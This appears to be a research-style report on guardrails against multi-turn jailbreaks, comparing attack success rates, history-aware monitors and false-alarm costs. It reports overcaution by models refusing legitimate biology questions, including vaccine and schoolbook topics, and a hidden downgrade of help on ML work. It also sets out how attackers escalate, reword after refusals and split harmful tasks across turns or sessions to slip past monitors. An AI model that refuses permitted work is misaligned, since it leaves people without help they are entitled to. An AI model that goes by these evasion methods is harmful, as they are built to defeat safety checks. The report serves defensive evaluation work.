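Refusal: 10(1 − p)

If the model can only answer fully or refuse, it should refuse once p exceeds 9.1%. If it can also give partial answers, it should start doing so at 1.4% and refuse only above 23%.

The benefit depends on how much of the full answer's harm the partial answer still carries. If it carried 90% instead of 30%, it would not be the best choice at any value of p. CAUTION is therefore useful only if the model is good at leaving out the right details.

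### Training the model or adding a separate guard

A model trained like TRACE already has the conversation in its context and can adapt its answer to its assessment of the conversation, so it doesn't need a second model to interpret the same references and half-finished requests. But it must write out that assessment, which averaged 251 tokens per turn in harmless conversations and 521 under attack.

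The main weakness is that the same model makes the assessment and writes the answer. If an attacker persuades it that a request is harmless, both the assessment and the answer will probably be wrong. Miah and colleagues also warn that someone who knows the format could try to manipulate the assessment directly, or plan an attack around the 11 cues.

A separate guard can catch some of these mistakes. Suppose the model and the guard each miss 15% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, about 2% of attacks (0.15 × 0.15) get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 15% still get through.

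Two models don't necessarily fail independently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote TRACE's training assessments and also helped select and plan the scenarios for TrajSafe. Both projects drew harmful tasks from HarmBench. An operator who combined TRACE and TrajSafe might find that they shared some blind spots.

TrajSafe also relies on the protected model to follow its instructions, and a model that an attacker has already manipulated might ignore them. TurnGate is a more reliable safeguard because it can withhold the reply whatever the model does.

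In the comparison by Miah and colleagues, the trained model easily beat an external guard, Llama Guard 3, which reduced the average attack success rate only to 55.1% even with the whole conversation. But Llama Guard 3 hadn't been trained on those attack methods, and a specialised guard can do much better. On the test by Guo and colleagues, the specialised guard TrajSafe reduced the share of hostile conversations that produced a harmful answer from 86.4% to 9.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. For GPT-5 mini, the share fell from 14.4% to 0.8%, while unnecessary refusals rose from 12.3% to 15.1%. Training for the task may matter more than whether the safeguard is inside or outside the model. A fair test would train the same small model on the same conversations, once to protect itself and once to guard another model.

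Training can also damage a model's other abilities. Guo and colleagues found that a safety-trained version of Qwen3-4B scored 63.1% on a general knowledge test, down from 72.1% for the ordinary version. Adding TrajSafe to the ordinary version left the score at 71.9%. TRACE's much smaller losses suggest that the damage depends on the training method. Still, a separate guard has an advantage for a company that rents its model, because the company can replace the guard without retraining anything.

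Where an operator can use both, the protected model is better placed to write a careful partial answer or ask a sensible question, while a separate guard should have the power to stop the reply that would complete the harm. The guard should preferably use a different base model and be trained on different attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that, with Claude, a probe and an external classifier worked better together than two external classifiers did, which supports choosing safeguards that make different mistakes.

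## How well do these guardrails hold up, and how much does the history matter?

Some multi-turn attacks succeeded against each of the 15 models that Cisco, a networking and security company, tested in 2026. It is harder to tell how much the conversation history contributed, because an attacker who sends ten messages also gets ten chances to succeed.

### Cisco's tests of 15 models

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and an average of 466 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt each message to the model's last reply. An attack counted as a success if Cisco's evaluation process judged that it had achieved its objective. The objectives ranged from profanity to murder.

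| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Five Claude models | 2.19% to 3.64% | 11.16% to 16.20% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

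These figures describe the models without the extra instructions and content filters that a finished product would add. They show how much a guardrail would have to catch, but they don't measure how well any guardrail works. In its summary of the study, Cisco concludes that protection has to move outside the model. That seems reasonable for a model that fails to resist most multi-turn attacks, but Cisco also sells that kind of protection.

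The Nova results are a good reason not to treat the difference between the two columns as the effect of conversation. An attacker in a conversation can always start with the single prompt, so more turns can't reduce a capable attacker's options. Nova 2 Lite's drop from 34.05% to 7.89% must come mostly from differences between the two sets of attacks. These differences could also explain part of the other models' increases.

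Turning on reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem before it answers, roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast. This comparison is much cleaner because the model and the test stayed the same. A customer would therefore learn very little from a single safety score for "Grok 4.1 Fast" that didn't specify whether reasoning was on.

Conley and Chang measure success per attack, and each conversation contained about 4.8 attacks on average. The 11.16% rate for Claude Opus 4.5 could therefore mean that about 11% of conversations contained a successful attack, if the successes were concentrated in as few conversations as possible, or about 54%, if no conversation contained more than one. An operator would probably care more about the rate per conversation, since one successful attack is enough to compromise a conversation.

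The sample is also too small to rank the models precisely. With 466 attacks, the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.5 is about 3 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.1116 × 0.8884 / 466) ≈ 0.029). Six models scored between 11% and 14%, so their order means little.

Gradual escalation was the least successful of five attack strategies, with an average success rate of 20.04% across the models. Role-play was the most successful, at 29.89%. The category closest to the explosives example is bomb threats, where two of 54 attacks (3.70%) succeeded across all 15 models. The match is loose, because that category is about threatening people with a bomb rather than learning to make one.

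### The biological-weapons tests

In July 2026, news outlets reported that Cisco had also tested chatbots on biological weapons. According to Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which retells a Wall Street Journal investigation, the researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation.

Digital Trends describes the results only as potentially dangerous answers, a much lower bar than usable instructions for making a weapon. "Within five turns" measures how quickly the attacks worked, not how often.

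The headline of *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) also reports success rates of up to 88%. That number matches Grok's result in the May study, which covered all kinds of harmful content, so it shouldn't be read as a success rate for bioweapon queries.

### More turns also mean more attempts

Repeated attempts add up the way repeated false alarms do. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A model could therefore look much weaker over ten turns than over one even if the history had no effect on it.

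The same calculation in reverse gives n, the number of independent single prompts that would match a multi-turn success rate:

n = ln(1 − multi-turn rate) / ln(1 − single-turn rate)

For Cisco's results, n is about 5 for Claude Opus 4.5 and for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, about 7 for Gemini 3 Pro, and about 10 for GPT-5.4. Ten independent attempts could therefore produce GPT-5.4's jump from 2.74% to 24.68% even if the history had no effect.

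They might not, because the formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success. If one request in ten always works and the other nine never do, the success rate is 10% after one attempt and still 10% after ten. Real requests probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Researchers could find out by repeating the single prompts and counting the successes.

A fair comparison must therefore give both kinds of attack the same number of attempts. If a multi-turn attacker sends five messages, a single-turn attacker should also get five, each in a new conversation, and be free to reword the request each time. If the multi-turn attacker can go back and try a different message, those extra messages count too.

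### The same request with and without its history

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, avoided this problem by judging replies to the same message in both conditions. They wanted to test whether these attacks require conversation history, a question they credit to an earlier paper, *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem*.

Kumarappan and Mujoo used GPT-5 to generate 1,500 scenarios, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content. Each scenario has five user messages that start innocently and end with a harmful request. They sent each model all five messages in order, and separately sent it the final message alone in a new conversation. The table gives the success rates.

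| Model | Illegal activities, final message alone | Illegal activities, with history | Offensive content, final message alone | Offensive content, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
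| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For GPT-4o mini, history made a large difference to requests about illegal activities. An attacker sending only the final message would need about 58 independent attempts to match the 33.5% success rate with the full conversation, so a few extra chances can't explain the difference. For GPT-5, two attempts would be enough. An attacker with five messages might do better by sending the final request five times, though nobody repeated the requests to check these estimates.

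History was less useful for offensive content, where the final message usually worked by itself on OpenAI's models. The history even lowered the success rate for GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini.

Kumarappan and Mujoo emphasise the contrast between model families: OpenAI's models were vulnerable to history, while Gemini was nearly immune. But they tested only one model each from Google and Anthropic, and OpenAI's models differed widely among themselves. On illegal activities, history added 32.8 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and only 2.6 for GPT-5 nano.

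"Nearly immune" also applies only to these scripts. The five messages stayed the same whatever the model replied, so the test can't show what would happen if someone changed course after a refusal. Cisco's adaptive attacks succeeded 73% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, a later model from the same company. The model and the test were both different, but the result is a reason for caution about calling a whole model family safe.

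Kumarappan and Mujoo propose a defence called "pretext stripping," in which the safety system checks the final message again without the earlier conversation. This should help with their scenarios, because the final message contains the entire harmful request and the earlier turns mainly make the model more willing to answer. It wouldn't help with the first user's fifth message in the explosives example, which asks only for more detail on the last answer. It is therefore useful as a second check, but it can't replace a check that includes the history.

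### Identical content in one message or several

In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) kept the content of harmful requests the same and changed only how it was divided. They disguised the requests with simple ciphers, then sent each one either as a single message or in several pieces. Qiu and Li appear to have later used the same collection to test JDPI.

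Across eight models, all now outdated, 21.0% of the single messages and 24.1% of the divided ones succeeded. These averages are close, but many attacks worked in only one form. Among the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when divided and 8.3% only as a single message. GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern, with a third of successful attacks working only as a single message.

Gibbs and colleagues ran each attack only once in each format, so chance could produce much of this pattern. Suppose the format makes no difference, and an attack works with probability p each time. Among attacks that work at least once in two tries, the share that work exactly once is

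2p(1 − p) / [1 − (1 − p)²] = 2(1 − p) / (2 − p)

This equals 50% when p is two thirds, which matches the combined figure for Claude 3 Opus (41.7% + 8.3%). The gap between those two percentages is better evidence that dividing the request helped. But the percentages could come from as few as 12 successful attacks, of which five worked only when the request was divided and one worked only as a single message.

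The researchers also tested two guardrails, the open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails and a judge they had built, on the same divided attacks with and without access to the earlier messages. With GPT-3.5 doing the judging, both missed more attacks when they had the history. The share missed rose from 45.5% to 62.2% for NeMo Guardrails and from 5.2% to 17.5% for the researchers' judge.

With GPT-4, both guardrails blocked every attack, with or without the history. But NeMo Guardrails also flagged 96.1% of completely harmless conversations, so its perfect block rate means little. The models are too old for these rates to matter now, but the experiment shows why developers should test whether a guardrail makes better decisions with the history than without it.

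### How much of the history does an attack need?

Some of the earlier messages in a successful multi-turn attack may no longer be necessary by the end. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) tested this in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* by removing the earliest user messages and sending the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation, where the model under attack wrote new replies.

Let v be the score the original attack reached, and v_k the score when only the last k messages remain. Wei and colleagues define the effective horizon as

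H = the smallest k for which v_k ≥ v − ε

where ε is the largest drop in score they allow. Dividing H by the original number of user messages gives the share of the history that the attack still needs.

For successful attacks with three or more messages, this share averaged between 0.5 and 0.6. In a larger test, it averaged 0.51, or about 2.6 messages, across 111 successful five-message attacks. For two-message attacks, the average was 0.73 with one attack method and 0.68 with another. The share for a two-message attack can only be 0.5 or 1, so the last message alone was enough in about 54% of cases with the first method and 64% with the second.

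These results suggest that recent context matters in many attacks, but the full build-up often doesn't. If the last message were always enough, the share for a five-message attack would be only 0.2. Wei and colleagues note that the removed messages may still have helped the attacker discover the later ones. In that case, the attacker used the early turns to search for wording that works, and the model didn't need them as context.

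The measure may underestimate how much history an attack needs. It takes the shortest version that works, and since the model's replies vary, a short version can work by chance. If each of the four shortened versions of a five-message attack has a 30% chance of succeeding, at least one will succeed with probability 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%, even though no single version is reliable. Replaying each version several times would reduce this problem.

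A guardrail still needs to read more than the last two or three messages. Even if those are enough to get the forbidden answer from the model, the guardrail needs enough context to tell an attacker from someone with a legitimate purpose. The novelist explains her purpose at turn 2, and a guardrail that discarded that message could wrongly block her later. But a guardrail shouldn't need a long build-up before it raises an alarm, because an attack may work without one.

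Wei and colleagues also tested how much TurnGate, the guard that tries to block the reply that completes the harm, needs to learn from later turns. In the original training, rewards from the rest of the conversation influence each decision to pass or block. When the researchers limited this influence to fewer turns and recalibrated the threshold, performance barely changed. Using only the current turn's reward worked nearly as well. TurnGate still read the conversation in every version, so these results show that its training can be simpler but don't show that it can work without the history.

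### Why recorded attacks overstate protection

Many of the detection rates in this field come from replays like the JDPI experiment, in which the attacker can't react to the guardrail. If the guardrail blocks turn 3, that counts as a success, but a real attacker might reword the message, back up a few turns or open a new chat.

If a real attacker could make ten independent attempts, a guardrail that catches 90% of recorded attacks would let at least one through about 65% of the time. Its recall is correct for the recordings but is a poor measure of whether it will stop a persistent person.

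Attempts against a real guardrail are rarely independent, since a guardrail that detects one version of a request will often detect the next. With five times as many attempts against TurnGate, the automated attacker's success rate rose from 26% to nearly 68%. If the attempts had been independent, it would have risen to 78% (1 − 0.74^5).

Recordings have a second bias. The attackers who produced them were usually facing a different safeguard, or none at all, so they had no reason to avoid the signs that the new guardrail detects. This bias can be large, as the 2024 human jailbreak study showed when people broke defences that had stopped nearly all automated attacks.

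Replaying recorded attacks can also make a guardrail look worse than it is. A recording may contain harmful replies from a weak model that the protected model would never have written, so missing such an attack might do no harm in practice. This is a reason to test the guardrail and the model together as well as separately.

### What a fair test would contain

An adaptive attacker should see everything a real user would see, including refusals and blocks, and be free to adjust its approach in response. Every guardrail being compared should face the same attackers, with the same limit on total messages across all the conversations an attacker opens. The results should show how the attack success rate grows with the number of attempts, since a guardrail that fails 5% of the time after one attempt could fail 10% or 60% of the time after fifty.

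Judges should assess everything the attacker has collected, because the answers in a splitting attack may be harmful only in combination. They should also distinguish replies that break a rule from replies that provide usable help. Cisco's test, which mixes profanity with violence, counts both as successes. Operators can't learn from such a test how often the guardrail prevents serious harm.

To measure the value of history, researchers should run the same attackers against three versions of the system: one with no guardrail, one with a guardrail that reads only the current message, and one with the same guardrail given access to the conversation. The training data, judging model and false-positive rate should be the same for both guardrails. Most published tables compare two different products, which mixes the effect of history with the effects of their other differences.

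Testing a guardrail on unseen attack types requires leaving every conversation produced by an attack method out of training. TRACE stopped familiar attacks considerably more often than new ones, and Mishra and colleagues' detector did worse than guessing on splitting attacks when it had not been trained on any. Conley and Chang recommend publishing results separately for each attack strategy, which would also help here because a good average can hide one strategy that nearly always works.

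Tests of guardrails need harmless conversations chosen as carefully as the attacks. In the 2024 experiment by Gibbs and colleagues, the researchers' GPT-4 judge flagged 2.1% of completely harmless conversations but 35.7% of harmless ones that contained alarming words. A test with only the first group would have made false alarms seem rare.

For explosives, the harmless look-alikes should include conversations with novelists, chemistry students and quarry engineers that match the attacks in length, subject and vocabulary. In some, the user should rephrase a question after a mistaken refusal, since returning to a refused request is one of the signs a guardrail may use to detect an attack. The guardrail should run after every turn, with a threshold chosen before the test, so that the false alarms reflect live use.

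Rare false alarms also require a large sample. If a guardrail flags none of n harmless conversations, the highest false-positive rate p that remains plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n. A clean result on 300 conversations therefore rules out a rate above about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 conversations, and those have to be the difficult ones.

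## How often do these guardrails stop legitimate users?

Published false-alarm rates vary widely. Anthropic's production classifiers flagged 0.05% of all queries, so they wrongly flagged at most 0.05%. Qiu and Li's JDPI detector wrongly flagged 45% of harmless conversations that contained alarming vocabulary, even with access to the user's earlier messages. The two systems are very different, and so are the conversations behind these figures. A rate measured on ordinary traffic is therefore a poor guide to how often a guardrail will block someone whose legitimate work involves alarming vocabulary, such as a safety officer at a quarry.

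### How history can count against a user

Using conversation history prevents some false alarms. It helped JDPI with those same alarming-sounding conversations, where the false alarm rate without history was 75%. But many people have good reasons to ask a series of questions that looks like escalation. For example, a mining historian might ask how a process worked and then why it killed people, and a safety officer has to ask what could cause an explosion before asking how to prevent one.

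The running score from the explosives example shows how this can go wrong. If a user's messages usually score r, the total settles near 5r. The rule keeps four fifths of that total and raises an alarm at 0.8, so the next message triggers it if its own score reaches

0.8 − 0.8 × 5r = 0.8 − 4r

The scores in this table are invented.

| User | Usual score | Settled total | Score that triggers the alarm |
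|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry student | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Mining historian | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Quarry safety officer | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The safety officer's subject uses up nearly all of her allowance before she asks anything unusual.

Suppose the guardrail mistakenly scores one message from each user at 0.50. The student's total rises to 0.70 and nothing happens. The safety officer's rises to 1.10, so the guardrail blocks her message. If it keeps that total, it also blocks her next eight messages, even though they are as ordinary as the ones it allowed before.

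A language model that rereads the transcript can make the same kind of mistake even if it keeps no running total. It can misread the same message at every check until that message drops out of the context window.

### Why most alarms may be wrong

Let π be the share of conversations that are attacks, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. Then

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

The next table applies DeepContext's recall of 0.83 and false-positive rate of 3.5%, both from the test by Albrethsen and colleagues, to a million conversations. The true attack rate is unknown, so every value in the first column is an assumption.

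| Share of attacks | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 34,650 | 19% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 34,965 | 2.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | about 35,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | about 35,000 | 0.02% |

The number of false alarms barely changes, because nearly everyone is harmless in every row. Only the number of attacks to find gets smaller.

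An alarm from this guardrail is still informative because it multiplies the odds of an attack by R/F, or about 24. If the base rate is one attack in 10,000, an alarm raises the probability to about 1 in 420. That could justify a closer look, but it is a poor reason to ban someone. A second alarm from an equally good check that made independent mistakes would raise the probability to about 5%. Two checks that read the same conversation probably won't be independent, though, since a safety officer whose questions falsely trigger one may well trigger the other.

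A service that flagged 0.05% of conversations would raise 500 alarms per million. If those included the same 83 attacks, about 17% of the alarms would be correct and the other 417 would be false. This is far better than 0.2%, but the figure of 83 comes from a different guardrail. Anthropic's 0.05% is also a share of queries rather than conversations, so the share of conversations with at least one flag could be several times higher.

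If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack and recall stays the same, the guardrail could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 12,000 for half its alarms to be correct. Showing a rate that low would take roughly 36,000 harmless test conversations with no false alarms, and DeepContext's test had 800.

### What harmless look-alikes add to a test

An average false-positive rate can also hide who gets blocked. Suppose 1% of a service's harmless users ask questions that resemble an attack, and the guardrail flags 30% of them but only 0.1% of everyone else. The overall rate is

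0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.4%

which looks respectable. But three quarters of the false alarms fall on that 1% of users. A random sample of 800 harmless conversations would contain about eight of theirs, too few to measure the problem.

Including harmless conversations that resemble attacks in a test also helps show whether a guardrail detects harmful intent or only a subject. If all the attacks are about explosives and all the harmless conversations are about holidays and spreadsheets, a detector that flags any mention of explosives gets a perfect score.

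TurnGate, the guard from Shen and colleagues, interrupted 16.6% of harmless conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity, the same subjects as the attacks in its test. DeepContext's rate was 3.5%, but its test was mostly general chat and everyday assistance. False alarms were much harder to avoid in TurnGate's test, so its higher rate doesn't make it the worse guardrail. JDPI's 45% came from an even more unusual test set, built around simple ciphers, so it's an unreliable guide to how the detector would treat a historian writing plain English.

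The 16.6% figure is probably closer than the 3.5% figure to what a chemist would experience. But AI models generated those conversations, and real chemists may ask clearer or stranger questions.

### The CDC and hantavirus

The best-known complaint of 2026 came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). During an outbreak of hantavirus, the agency's researchers reportedly found that Claude's safeguards got in the way of their work on a pathogen, according to Digital Trends' account of the Wall Street Journal investigation. Constantin writes more bluntly that Claude "blocked" them.

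The outbreak was probably the one on a cruise ship that the Los Angeles Times covered in May in *‘The CDC is not even a player.’* (2026), an article in which experts criticised the agency's slow response. It isn't clear how the researchers were using Claude, since the news site NOTUS had reported that the CDC's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services, was disabling its employees' access to it after a dispute between Anthropic and the government.

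Digital Trends gives no details of the blocked questions and includes no response from Anthropic. The case is good evidence that people doing serious work run into these restrictions, but nothing in the account suggests that earlier messages caused the blocks, so it is weak evidence about contextual guardrails. A single message may have been enough to trigger them. In *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, an anonymous forum post from that May, pell described asking Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. Claude paused the chat and offered to continue with an older model.

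The closest Anthropic has come to a public answer concerns a later model, Claude Fable 5, and doesn't mention the CDC. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The company expected many false alarms and accepted them because it thought misuse could be catastrophic, and because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* collected users' complaints from July about refusals to answer questions on topics commonly taught in schools, along with a notice in which Anthropic called the safeguards "intentionally broad right now".

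On 7 August, Anthropic announced an update to the classifier. Over the preceding weeks, it had rewritten the underlying rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts to comment and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, the number of biology queries that triggered the safeguard fell by about 85%. Anthropic didn't report how many of the remaining blocks were mistakes, or whether the new version misses more attacks. It confirmed that virology, toxicology and molecular design would still trigger the safeguard, so a virologist at the CDC might have noticed little difference.

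Digital Trends reports that OpenAI executives were reluctant to make ChatGPT refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on it. But after OpenAI upgraded the model in the summer of 2025, hundreds of users asked about poisons and biological weapons, and experts who later read some of the conversations judged part of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned accounts involved in those exchanges, but only after the users had received the answers.

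### Verified access for professionals

One remedy is to verify users and relax the safeguards for those with a professional need. Anthropic was already exempting some users from its classifiers' restrictions in 2025, and it now runs a Life Sciences Verification Program with more permissive safeguards for biology. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes two versions of the same model. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone. Mythos 5.1 has safeguards that support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and is available only through trusted access programmes.

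OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". The programme accepts select institutions that have service agreements with the company, after a review that covers biosafety and security controls.

Verification could help a lot, because false alarms are concentrated among look-alike users. In the invented example above, relaxing the guardrail for half of these users would remove up to 38% of all false alarms. But novelists, amateur historians and students at small colleges have no credentials to show, and the programmes described here cover only biology and cybersecurity, so they would not help the quarry. Verified accounts are also more valuable to thieves than ordinary ones.

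A credential also doesn't establish what the work is for. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes a scientist who asked Claude for help with a grant application to make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. Such research can lead to vaccines. Anthropic was worried partly because it could tell that the work would take place at a military research institute, but it didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the results into a weapon. A verification programme that checked only whether the user was a real scientist at a real institute might have allowed the request. Anthropic can't rule out that the block was a false alarm.

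### Milder responses

If most alarms are false, a milder response can reduce the harm to legitimate users. When Fable 5's biology classifier flags a request, Opus 5, a capable model with weaker biology skills, answers it instead. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that Anthropic also limited suspicious accounts to older models such as Claude Sonnet 4.

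A weaker model is a safe substitute only if its own safeguards are adequate. Leong describes a user who responded to a refusal from Claude by using virtual private networks to hide and trying less restricted models. The weaker model may also not be capable enough to help an honest professional. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

Operators also have to decide whether to tell users when a guardrail has acted. Anthropic originally designed Fable 5 to give less effective help with developing advanced language models without notifying the user. After an outcry, the company made the safeguard visible, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes its apology: "We made the wrong tradeoff". A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the restrictions "do not affect the vast majority of coding and ML work." Even if that's right, a hidden downgrade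 is especially bad for the few people it affects by mistake, because they may act on a poor answer without knowing that a better one exists, and they have no reason to explain themselves or complain. With a visible notice, attackers also learn that the guardrail has reacted, but this seems less harmful when nearly everyone who sees the notice is innocent.

### Forgetting old suspicion faster

The running score could also shrink by two fifths at each turn instead of one fifth. The safety officer's total would then settle at 0.375, and the misread message would raise it only to 0.725, too low to trigger the alarm. The next table applies both rates to the explosives example. In its last row, the first user happens to ask two harmless questions, scored 0.05 each, just before he asks for practical detail.

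| Conversation | Shrinks by a fifth | Shrinks by two fifths |
|---|---|---|
| Novelist | False alarm at turn 6 | No alarm |
| First user | Alarm at turn 5 | Alarm at turn 6 |
| First user with two extra questions | Alarm at turn 8 | No alarm |

If the guardrail forgets earlier messages faster, it doesn't stop the novelist and catches the original attack only one turn later, but it misses the attack that includes a pause. An operator could instead keep the slower forgetting and stop counting a message once a later one explains it. This would help the novelist, but it would also help an attacker who gives a convincing explanation.

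### Appeals and privacy

An appeal lets a person correct the guardrail's mistake, and each successful one provides a labelled example of a kind that tests tend to lack. But appeals are slow. A novelist who has lost her account can wait a week for a reply, but a researcher in the middle of an outbreak can't. The notice that pell described included a way to send feedback, which may improve the next version of the filter but doesn't reopen the conversation.

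The time needed to review appeals depends on the false-positive rate. If one wrongly flagged user in 20 appeals and each appeal takes ten minutes to review, 35,000 false alarms per million conversations would create about 290 hours of work, while 417 would create about three and a half hours. Reviewers can't approve every appeal, because attackers can appeal too.

A contextual guardrail can check the transcript that arrives with each request and then discard it, but appeals, human review and slower automated searches require storing the conversation and reading it later. In a 2025 safeguards document, Anthropic describes using more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks that the live ones missed, which requires stored text.

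If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, reviewers who read every conversation flagged at DeepContext's error rates would open about 420 harmless ones for each attack they found. Many of these would come from people discussing their health, their employer's hazards or an unpublished book. Even if only flagged conversations were stored, nearly all of them would belong to innocent people.

Some customers use zero-data-retention services, which don't keep the text once the model has replied. This can protect patient privacy at a hospital, but it can also hide misuse. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* reports that after Anthropic banned the people behind the virus grant application, they repeatedly tried to reach Claude through such services. A live guardrail can still block a reply there, but nobody can check later whether its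 decision was right.

Customers had evidently complained about data retention before Fable 5.1 came out, since Anthropic lists it with price and safeguards among the feedback it tried to address. Deleting conversations quickly protects people the guardrail flags by mistake, but it can also destroy the evidence they would need to win an appeal.

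## What can a guardrail not learn from one conversation?

The running score in the explosives example starts at zero in every new conversation. If the first user had split his six messages into three conversations of two, with the same scores, the totals would have ended at 0.14, 0.46 and 0.77. None reaches the alarm threshold of 0.8, although the same scores in one conversation trigger the alarm at turn 5.

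If he split the conversation and sent his fifth message in a new chat, he would have to name the subject again, because that message only asks for more detail on the last answer. Naming it would give a per-message filter more information. But people do split their requests. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group Talos published findings from prompt logs on criminals' computers. The criminals had divided their work so that no single request looked harmful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*.

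### Recognising a divided task

A monitor that has all the parts of a task can do fairly well. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. It started with 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks that Chen and colleagues had already split into smaller requests for a 2025 paper on lightweight sequential monitors. Each harmful task had three to thirteen parts. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, played the agent and made up the results of its tool calls. All the requests for one task stayed in one transcript.

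Each monitor scored the transcript from 1 to 10 as it grew and raised a flag when the score reached a threshold. Pramod and colleagues allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of the harmless transcripts. They also measured timing. Let E be the message in which the agent first commits to anything harmful, and O the action that completes the harmful goal. A first flag at message t* is on time if

E ≤ t* ≤ O

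An earlier flag may interrupt work that is still harmless, and a later one can't prevent the harm. The table shows four monitors that all use Gemma 4 as the judge.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Attacks flagged | Flagged on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Everything so far | The agent's action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Everything so far | What the requests are for, taken together | 95.6% | 16.6% |
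| User messages and tool results so far | The probability of a harmful goal | 94.4% | 13.6% |

The first two rows give one of the cleaner measurements of how much conversation history helps, because they use the same judging model, question and limit on false alarms. Reading the whole transcript raised the share of attacks flagged by about 16 percentage points. The last row uses one of Chen and colleagues' own prompts.

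Nearly all the badly timed flags came early. The monitor in the third row often flagged the user's message just before the agent committed to anything, which is acceptable timing for a guardrail that has to stop the next reply. After adjusting for this, Pramod and colleagues found that this monitor did about as well as the one in the second row. The timing figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best threshold for each monitor on the test transcripts. With thresholds fixed beforehand, Gemma's scores fell by about 12 points on average.

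The 10% limit on false alarms is much too high for a live service, where harmful tasks are so rare that nearly every flag would be a mistake.

Pramod and colleagues also made versions of the harmful transcripts in which the agent refuses. With most of the judging models, monitors that judged the agent's action still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts, even when the agent refused at the first harmful step. Blocking such a conversation achieves nothing because the model has already declined, but the request may be worth remembering for someone monitoring the account.

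### A record for each account

When the pieces are in separate chats, something has to collect them before a monitor can judge them. The simplest way is to keep a record for each account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built one that works in four steps:

1. A version of Llama Guard 3, trained on examples of divided requests, scores each message the user sends.
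2. The record keeps up to 30 messages with the highest scores, however old they are.
3. When a new message arrives, a second classifier reads the record and labels the user harmful or harmless.
4. If the label is harmful, the provider refuses the user's later requests.

Single messages gave the detector little information. The ordinary Llama Guard 3 had a ROC AUC of 0.60 on pieces of divided requests and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts, and training on the attacks raised these to 0.76 and 0.89. When the trained Llama Guard also read the record, its AUC for harmful users was 0.79, barely better than its 0.76 for single messages. Adding the record helped Llama 3 70B, a larger general model from 2024, more, with its AUC going from 0.71 to 0.86. Brown and colleagues conclude that stronger models make better use of the record. A current model might therefore do better still.

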